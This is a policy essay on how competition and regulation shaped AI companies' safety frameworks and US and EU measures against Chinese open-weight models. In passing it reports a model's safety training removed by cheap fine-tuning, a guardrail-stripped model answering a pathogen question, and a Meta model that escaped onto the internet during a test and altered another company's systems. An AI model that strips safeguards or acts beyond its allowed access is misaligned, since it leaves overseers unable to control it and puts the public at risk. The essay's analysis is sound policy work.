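A determined user can sometimes remove a model's safety training instead of switching to a rival's model. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own customisation service, using ten training examples that cost less than $0.20.

Public evidence on dangerous uses consists more of demonstrations than of actual cases. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was correct. The demonstration shows that an attacker refused by a stricter model could get a response from a model like this one, but not that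 any attacker has done so.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a strict company's safeguards cost money and prevent little harm, which gives the company a reason to relax them. OpenAI included this reasoning in the second version of its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI rates a capability "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of risk. It promises not to release a model with a High capability without sufficient safeguards.

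OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust the level of safeguards it requires if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and conclude that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stricter.

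OpenAI's promise to keep stricter safeguards than a rival would mean little if the rival had published its model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. OpenAI could greatly weaken its own safeguards and still be stricter, so the real limit would be its own judgement of overall risk.

In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the safeguards on those models, when it decides whether an OpenAI model's safeguards are sufficient. The conditions in the framework's adjustment clause don't apply to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could affect a decision without any announcement.

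Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of another change in the same update, which ended mandatory tests of whether models could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it dropped those tests because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and did not mention competitors.

The timing suggests that DeepSeek did not inspire the adjustment clause, although R1 had appeared three months earlier. Anthropic had adopted a broad clause of this kind in October 2024, before R1. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks measured risk partly against competitors' models. American developers were already planning for a careless rival, who could as easily have been another American company.

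### Why matching a lax rival can increase risk

OpenAI argues that lowering safeguards adds little risk once an equally capable model is available without them. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable but doubt that companies can show that it holds. A company would have to measure the capabilities of a competitor's model and the strength of its safeguards, some of which may be secret. It might overestimate the capabilities or underestimate the safeguards, and either mistake would save the company money.

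Even with perfect information, the argument holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. A terrorist may know only the most famous chatbot, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a model sometimes encourages self-harm, the number of victims depends on how many people use it, so a second careless company with millions of users adds more victims.

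Small changes can also add up. Suppose that each time a company relaxes its safeguards, total risk rises by 2%, an increase everyone agrees is not meaningful. After ten such decisions across the industry, risk has risen by about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). A fixed limit would eventually stop this, but relative thresholds would not. DeepSeek's threshold uses the leading closed models as well as downloadable ones for comparison, so an American developer and a Chinese one could each cite the other's releases.

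Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison seems right for accidents, but it leaves out attackers, who can choose between AI models. A rival's laxity therefore matters somewhat for misuse.

### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened this clause in October 2024. If another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" and would press the US government to regulate.

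The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer contains that clause. Anthropic had made it unnecessary in February by reducing its own commitments. The company now lists the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever others do, and separately recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It moved protection against theft of its weights by the most capable state hackers from the commitments to the recommendations. It also dropped language implying that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risk acceptably low.

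According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy started with strict safeguards that Anthropic could lower if its rivals were lax. The new one starts lower, and Anthropic promises to go further if all its serious competitors have strong protections or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and it now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

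This is the best documented case of commercial pressure on a company's safety commitments, because Anthropic gives competition as the reason. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But it adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it was acting on a forecast rather than responding to a rival's release. It also does not single out Chinese or open-weight developers in this argument.

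Williams and Freund report other causes. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also thought that the highest security standard was not yet achievable and that sufficient regulation was unlikely. The *Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls that explanation oversimplified but not wrong. Some outsiders felt deceived. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment.

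Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still treats rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to accept more risk. When a model could seriously help people cause harm, reviewers consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If similar models have few protections, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise to announce such a judgement or to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

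Google has tightened other parts of its Frontier Safety Framework. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it removed that sentence in September. The April 2026 version added lower thresholds that trigger checks earlier. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement but finds that Google still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

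Meta moved furthest from judging its models against those of rivals. Under its 2025 framework, a model was dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a competitor's equally capable release could make Meta's model look safe. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, the main test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Meta also compares the danger with what people could do without general-purpose AI, rather than what they could do with another company's model. The older wording remains only in part of the definition of the highest risk level.

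| Framework | What a rival's weak safeguards can change | Limits on this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its required safeguards | Confirmation, public notice, staying stricter than the rival, no meaningful rise in overall risk |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic need not adopt its stronger industry-wide recommendations | It keeps a list of safeguards whatever others do |
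| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Reviewers may accept more misuse risk | No specific conditions |
| Meta, April 2026 | Little, since the main test asks what people could do without AI | Safeguards must reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has used a rival's weak safeguards to justify its own decisions. OpenAI's clause requires it to announce any adjustment, so any use that followed the rules would be public. Williams and Freund discuss Anthropic's old clause as something the company could have triggered, which suggests that Anthropic dropped it without ever using it. Google's reviewers could give some weight to rivals' weak safeguards at every release without outsiders knowing.

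### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Customers can also press AI companies to loosen their rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to insist on terms that allowed "any lawful use" of the models it bought. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

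The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When the company refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Its rivals were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. xAI had already done so, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the deadline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the same two limits, but it also allowed all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law to define the limits. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added explicit wording against domestic surveillance. Google reached an agreement for classified work in April.

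The Pentagon's threat was credible because it could turn to other capable suppliers, just as refused drone buyers had turned to China. But no foreign supplier was competing for this work, so the dispute is evidence that more flexible rivals can undermine a company's limits, not that permissive exports do. It also shows that exclusion can penalize strict standards as well as lax ones, since the Pentagon shut out a supplier for being too strict, whereas European ports shut out substandard ships.

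Anthropic could afford to refuse. It reported annualised revenue of about $14 billion that February, so a $200 million contract was worth at most 1.4% of one year's sales. The supply-chain designation put much more revenue at risk, because defence contractors might also have to stop using Claude. In the same week, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy, which covers catastrophic risks, and weakened its promises about future safeguards. It kept the disputed limits, which concerned how customers could use its models.

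OpenAI's amendment suggests that a strict supplier can influence a more flexible one. Public attention to Anthropic's limits probably made it harder for OpenAI to sign an agreement without similar language, even though the Pentagon preferred fewer conditions.

### Governments and the argument from competition

President Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later Trump signed a new order that presented existing AI policies as obstacles to American leadership.

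DeepSeek published R1 on the day Biden's AI order was repealed, but the release can't have been the cause. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, and the American stock market did not react to R1 until a week later. The arguments for repeal included general rivalry with China, a dislike of regulation, and the claim that the order imposed left-wing ideas on AI. After January, DeepSeek became a useful example for people who already held these views.

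The fight over state laws is a better test of how persuasive the competition argument is. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. AI companies had used similar language. In March, OpenAI warned the government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

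The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Many senators cared more about child safety, artists' rights or the powers of their states. Trump tried again in December by executive order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money.

US states kept passing AI safety laws. California's law for the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, New York passed one that applies from 2027, and Illinois legislators passed another in May 2026. Colorado postponed its law on AI in decisions such as hiring, which was due to take effect in February 2026, until June. But foreign competition was at most a secondary reason for the delay, since the state's governor had expressed doubts when he signed the law in 2024 and local businesses had complained about the cost.

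The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants. The EU's governments and parliament reached a deal the following May to postpone most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. European companies, including Mistral, had asked for a pause in 2025, citing competitiveness. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

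The delay was also partly practical. Standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply, and some countries had not appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. These would have been problems even without foreign competitors. If fear of Chinese models had driven the decision, the obvious rules to delay would have been those for general-purpose models, which apply directly to Mistral and its rivals. Those rules took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the EU's powers to enforce them followed a year later.

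The Commission also withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, saying it foresaw no agreement. It announced the planned withdrawal on 11 February 2025, the same day as Vance's speech, but it must have prepared the announcement earlier. A separate EU law, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, will make AI developers strictly liable for defective products.

The clearest case of popular open-weight models weakening a safety rule is in the United States. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. MacCarthy reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a lobby group for smaller companies. The campaign began when some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models. In his view, the campaign won more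 than it needed, because opposing a ban on the models doesn't require exempting them from safety reviews.

If MacCarthy is right, the pressure came largely from Americans who benefit from open models. Start-ups build products on cheap Chinese models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Even if they don't want weak safeguards, both have a reason to oppose a rule that might make the models harder to get. The programme is secretive, though, so outsiders can't tell how much the campaign mattered.

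### Whether giving up oversight buys security

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must abandon safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this idea rests on three false assumptions.

1. Deregulation produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
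2. Safety rules seriously slow innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment.
3. Moving faster without rules makes a country safer. He expects it to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first, then biological weapons, and eventually to leave countries with systems they can't control.

If every country reasons this way, each gives up its protections and none gains a lasting advantage. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation".

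Abiri's point about speed is strong, but it also helps his opponents. If capabilities spread within months, one country's safeguards can't keep those capabilities from attackers for long either. This is the best reply to him, and Anthropic's collective action argument is a version of it. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it loses its influence over how the technology develops, and the others build the dangerous models anyway.

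The reply is much stronger against a long pause than against ordinary oversight. The US review lasts 30 days, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The UK AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a 30-day delay would use up between 14% and 25% of that lead. A fixed review delays each release by a month, but the delays don't accumulate, and developers can keep working on new models during the review. Reporting incidents or publishing test results needn't delay a release at all. Deregulation can therefore provide a meaningful advantage only if the rules it removes cause much longer delays than these.

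Abiri's evidence that rules help innovation is less convincing. He relies partly on research into environmental regulation, including the review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found small effects on competitiveness. Pollution control is a small part of most factories' costs, but nobody knows whether this will be true of safety work on advanced AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who also favour regulation, concede that Europe's shortage of leading AI companies illustrates the risk of regulating too heavily, although limited venture capital also contributed.

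Graylin and Rosenwasser add that China already regulates AI. Companies there must pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public, and officials had registered more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. The rules are much stricter about political content than about hacking or biology. They also take Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips as a sign that it isn't putting the AI race ahead of everything else. But Beijing could equally be preparing for a longer race with its own chips.

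Abiri thinks the argument about competition with China persists because it suits technology companies and politicians. If so, competition is often a pretext, and American companies would oppose regulation even if Chinese rules were stricter. This explains the repeal of Biden's order better than a reaction to any particular Chinese model would.

### Rules that held or became stricter

Some rules became stricter during the same period. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets California's safety law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The company keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. In this case, two governments with large markets moved a company towards more disclosure, much as California once pushed carmakers to cut exhaust emissions.

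However, California's law lets large developers change the safety frameworks they must publish and follow, as long as they publish their reasons. A company whose framework includes an adjustment clause could use that clause and still comply.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that American companies couldn't slow down because China would not. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in June 2026 he endorsed binding tests before release, with government power to block unsafe models. They conclude that the older argument has collapsed, but under its July policy Anthropic still refuses to adopt the strictest measures alone. That refusal is compatible with supporting binding tests, because a law would also apply to Anthropic's American rivals.

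The EU's deal to delay its high-risk rules also included a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, after the scandal over Grok. The ban is hard to reconcile with a general race to the bottom.

Meta applied its stricter framework within months. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated the model "high risk" before safeguards, and the company released the model in July after concluding, in its own assessment, that its protections had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". On 5 August, Meta disclosed that a configuration mistake had let the model onto the internet during an outside contractor's hacking test, and that the model had altered another company's internal systems.

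## Attempts to limit Chinese models from outside, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, American officials looked for ways to keep Chinese open-weight models out of the country, or at least to slow their developers down. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions and blacklisting (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*).

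Kratsios and Bessent accused Moonshot of theft and of getting around chip controls. K3's safeguards were not part of the complaint, and they could have made the same accusations against the developer of a model that refused every dangerous request. A penalty for theft may discourage theft, but it gives a developer no reason to train a safer model.

### Why published weights escape export control

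Export controls restrict what leaves a country. When an American downloads Kimi K3, the file enters the United States, so there is no American export to control. American export rules also exclude published technology, and Gomes points out that this exemption automatically covers every open-weight model.

Other American laws cover imports and foreign transactions. The most powerful is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block dealings with foreigners in an emergency. It exempts "informational materials", an exemption courts relied on to stop parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects a ban on a free model file to run into the same problem, though it is unclear whether weights count as information or as a working product.

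The government can more easily control chips, hosting and paid services. Chips are physical objects with owners, cloud companies run models on their own machines and can stop, and banks can block payments for paid services. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The government's power over hosting is uncertain, however, given the legal doubts about the June order against Anthropic.

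### Blacklists and sanctions

In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai, under its other name, Zhipu, on the Entity List, the blacklist it had used against NSO. The company has since published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its own systems. The listing may have made it harder for Z.ai to get chips, but it didn't stop the company from publishing models or Americans from downloading them. Listing Moonshot or DeepSeek would probably have no more effect.

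Sanctions would go further. Under IEEPA the Treasury could freeze a developer's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Sanctions on Moonshot would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to pay for its hosted access, and would also outlaw the separate agreements it requires from large companies hosting K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which requires no payment or contract, so a host could argue that it has no dealings with Z.ai. Sanctions would therefore do more damage to developers that keep some control over their models than to those that give it up.

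Hosts might remove a sanctioned model even if the law didn't require it. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a free program for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency payments, and GitHub, the main download site for its code, promptly took the code down. About five weeks later the Treasury explained that people could still lawfully copy and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had no power to block the parts of the program that nobody could alter.

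As of 20 November 2026, officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies over the models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). As of 6 December, new blacklistings and sanctions were still only threats.

### Government purchases and public disclosure

On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Federal law lets the department order those agencies to secure their systems and remove risky suppliers, so the ban did not require any power over DeepSeek itself.

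Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* that officials said the models "present multiple threat vectors", including servers in China and the chance that China could obtain sensitive data. DeepSeek said this overstretched the concept of national security. Its objection has some force when an agency runs a model on its own machines, since the model then doesn't need to send anything to China, but much less for DeepSeek's own app.

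The ban covered one developer. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. Agencies may not always know which model a contractor has built into a product.

Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the ban to influence software companies and cloud providers too. A company that sells the same program to agencies and private customers would have to remove DeepSeek for everyone or maintain two versions. If two versions cost too much, the company would apply the federal rule to all its customers, which would fit Bradford's account of the Brussels effect. But switching models is often cheap, so many companies could keep two versions.

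In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without a restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. One likely target was Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them all through approved American providers.

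As of 6 December the disclosure plan was still under discussion, and it was unclear whether it would become a formal rule. Disclosure would help officials count users, which they can't do well now. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. Disclosure would do little about safeguards, because Airbnb would have to post the same notice whether its provider ran strong filters around Qwen or no filters at all.

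### Chips in foreign data centres

The most forceful American measure was a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which let them use hardware they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department skipped the usual public consultation, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

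According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre changes its use of the chips later. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

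"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them:

- 760 H100s perform at most about 7.6 × 10^17 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Training a model with 10^25 operations would take them about five months at full speed, which real training never reaches. A model with 10^26 operations would take more than four years.
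- The same chips have about 61 terabytes of memory, enough to hold roughly 20 copies of Kimi K3 at one byte per weight.

A Chinese company can therefore still serve a modest number of foreign customers from a data centre abroad, but it can't train a leading model there without a licence. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to operate as one, so splitting the work between them doesn't avoid the licence requirement.

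Early signs suggest the rule matters. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Asian data centres have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October, though the slump in AI shares may also have reduced demand.

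The rule might also encourage permissive exports, because developers short of chips give up less by releasing their models openly. It formally abolished the export category for model weights, which was left over from the AI Diffusion Rule and existed only on paper.

### Defences against distillation

American AI companies can act against distillation without a new law, because their terms of service forbid it and they control access to their models. Stout reports Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average of about 670 exchanges per account could look like ordinary heavy use. The accounts are easier to detect as a group, since a provider can see how customers create accounts, pay, hide their location and phrase their requests.

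These defences appear to be working. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of Reuters' sources said that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the chip rule could push the release to early 2027 or beyond. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the same pressure on tactics that Chinese developers have long relied on.

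A slower release schedule would give defenders more time to fix software flaws. If a laboratory releases a model every six months, its latest model is three months old on average. With one release a year, the average age is six months. If its models are always equally far behind the best closed ones on the day of release, the slower schedule adds three months to the average delay. That would be a substantial gain, since the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind at hacking.

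Other laboratories could fill the gap, however, and restrictions can lead companies to find substitutes. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and by the company's account matches models three to four times as large. Stout cites a study by Ernest Liu and three other economists of American export controls on China from 2007. It found that imports of the controlled goods fell at first, and that the affected Chinese companies then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies.

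### The EU's powers over foreign models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count offering a model for public download as placing it on the market, so the Act covers Moonshot and DeepSeek.

Developers of open models have lighter duties. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or appoint a representative in the EU, but they must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Two limits on this exemption matter for Chinese suppliers:

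1. It doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if a developer used more than 10^25 operations in training, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, even if the weights are public.
2. The licence has to be truly open. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some users to obtain a separate commercial agreement, so Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify.

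Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to fix the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, into compliance.

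Collecting a fine from a Chinese start-up with no European assets would be difficult, and nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. In practice, a withdrawal order would have to work through download sites and cloud companies. A developer can also try to avoid EU rules by excluding the EU in its licence. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea, though Europeans can still download the files. Under the guidelines, a company that builds a product for the EU market on a model whose developer has clearly excluded the EU takes on the developer's duties, so the Commission has a company within its reach to hold responsible.

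The Commission does not appear to have used its new powers on any Chinese developer as of 6 December 2026. European authorities have relied more on privacy law. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, but the weights remained available.

### Cloud companies and download sites as ports

Download sites and cloud companies are the nearest equivalents to the ports where European governments inspect foreign ships, but they are easier to avoid. A ship has to stop at a port on every voyage, while a user needs to download a model only once. If Hugging Face doesn't offer the file, the user can try the Chinese site ModelScope or ask someone who already has it. Cloud companies are harder to avoid than download sites, because few organizations own enough chips to run a model as large as K3.

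A cloud company can also, without the developer's help, put filters around a model that has weak safeguards, whereas a port inspector can only detain a ship until its owner repairs it. Concordia AI's tests of a DeepSeek model suggest that such filters can make a large difference.

Liability could give hosts a reason to add filters. Stout argues that companies providing access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent misuse at the lowest cost, though he does not propose making them liable. No American law makes a host liable just for offering a model with weak safeguards. Victims can sue for negligence, but it is unclear whether the law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts would also protect a company that runs someone else's model.

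Under new EU rules that apply from 9 December, an importer can be liable for a defective product, including software, if the manufacturer is outside the EU. The rules exempt free software supplied outside a commercial activity, so they are more likely to affect a company selling access to GLM-5.2 than someone sharing the model file. They mainly provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone hacked with the help of a model would struggle to show that the model was defective.

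The inequality for ship registries, E > p × S, helps compare these channels. E is again the gain from laxity, p is the chance of exclusion, and S is the business at stake. The values of p below are rough judgements about the United States over the next year.

| Channel | p | Business at stake for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Under 0.01 | Almost no revenue, some influence |
| Model on an American cloud | 0.1 to 0.2 | None directly under an MIT licence, a share of revenue for K3 |
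| Federal civilian contract | About 1 for DeepSeek, perhaps 0.5 for other Chinese developers | Small |

The estimate for downloads is 0.005, which is the chance that Washington persuades American sites to remove a Chinese developer's files (perhaps 0.1) multiplied by the chance that a user then can't find another copy (perhaps 0.05). The estimate for clouds is higher because a handful of companies could carry out a ban quickly, and officials have already made threats and begun investigations. It isn't even higher because Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, have publicly opposed broad limits on open weights.

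Raising p would still not improve safeguards if the exclusion depends only on nationality. A developer gains from tightening only if doing so lowers its risk of exclusion by enough:

(p if lax − p if strict) × S > E

DeepSeek's chance of exclusion from federal contracts, p, is about 1 whether or not its models refuse dangerous requests, so the ban gives it no reason to change. If cloud companies instead tested every model for misuse, whatever its origin, a lax model might have a 0.3 chance of exclusion and a strict one 0.05. With S = 100, tightening would then be worth 25, enough to outweigh an E of 20. European port inspections worked this way, because an owner could get a ship released by repairing it. Among the 2026 measures, the AI Act comes closest to this approach because it sets the same duties for American, European and Chinese developers.

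### The argument over banning the models

American officials who favour limits worry about dependence as well as theft. In the foreword to the House committees' report, the chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. Congress's intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and replacing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

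The comparison with Huawei probably exaggerates how hard it is to switch models. A company can often change models by altering a few lines of code, whereas a carrier has to send engineers to its towers. Switching is harder for companies that have adapted a model heavily. Thomson Reuters, for example, says it substantially retrained Qwen to meet its own standards, and it would have to repeat that work if it switched. The committees mainly recommend building an American alternative, tracking use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation and working with allies.

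Two groups of companies published letters against broad limits in July. The Little Tech Association and 179 start-ups published theirs on 22 July. According to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), they claimed that almost half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models, and that a full ban would put many out of business. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft and other large companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), it had 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon and OpenAI, though OpenAI signed later than most. Microsoft put the final count at more than 270.

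The signatories of the second letter argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach or misuse them too. They accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, but they want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions on distillation. Many have a commercial interest, including Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computers to people who run open models, but these companies are also well placed to know how much American software depends on these models.

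Dean Ball of OpenAI made an economic case against open weights, which Stout describes and criticises. Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because, if a free model nearly matches an expensive one within months, the expensive model's developer has little time to recover its costs, and investors will fund fewer advances. He expects a world dominated by open weights to end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, which he calls "full AI communism".

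Stout replies that customers who value the best models will keep paying for them, and that free software such as Linux shifted profits to other products without ending investment. Current spending supports him, since closed models still receive most of the money on OpenRouter. But he goes too far in arguing that Ball can't believe both that frontier models are valuable and that open weights will end investment in them. An invention can be valuable to society even if copying keeps its inventor from recovering the cost, which is the usual argument for patents. Ball's case also has little to do with safeguards, since a perfectly safe free model would take the same revenue from closed developers.

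Ion Stoica's foreign availability argument was about restrictions on American developers, but it also casts doubt on whether an American ban on Chinese models would work, because an attacker in another country could ignore the ban. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* adds that limits on American open-weight releases would push users in other countries towards Chinese models, which it says already account for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face.

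Stoica's objection is weaker against measures that act before a model is public. Chip limits and defences against distillation can make the next free model less capable or delay it, even for attackers beyond the reach of American courts. Filters at cloud companies can also stop people who lack the hardware to run a large model. None of these measures would remove the models that well-equipped attackers already have.

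### The September summit

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in late September. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to work on a memorandum to prevent military crises and extended their trade truce by two months. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The title of November's chip rule already uses the new term.

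An incident channel could be useful if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country. The government under attack might mistake this for a deliberate operation, because it may not know at first whose agent is responsible. Hugging Face didn't know for days whose agent had broken into its systems. A quick call could prevent retaliation. The channel would help much less if someone had used a downloaded model, because neither government could identify the user from the model or switch the model off.

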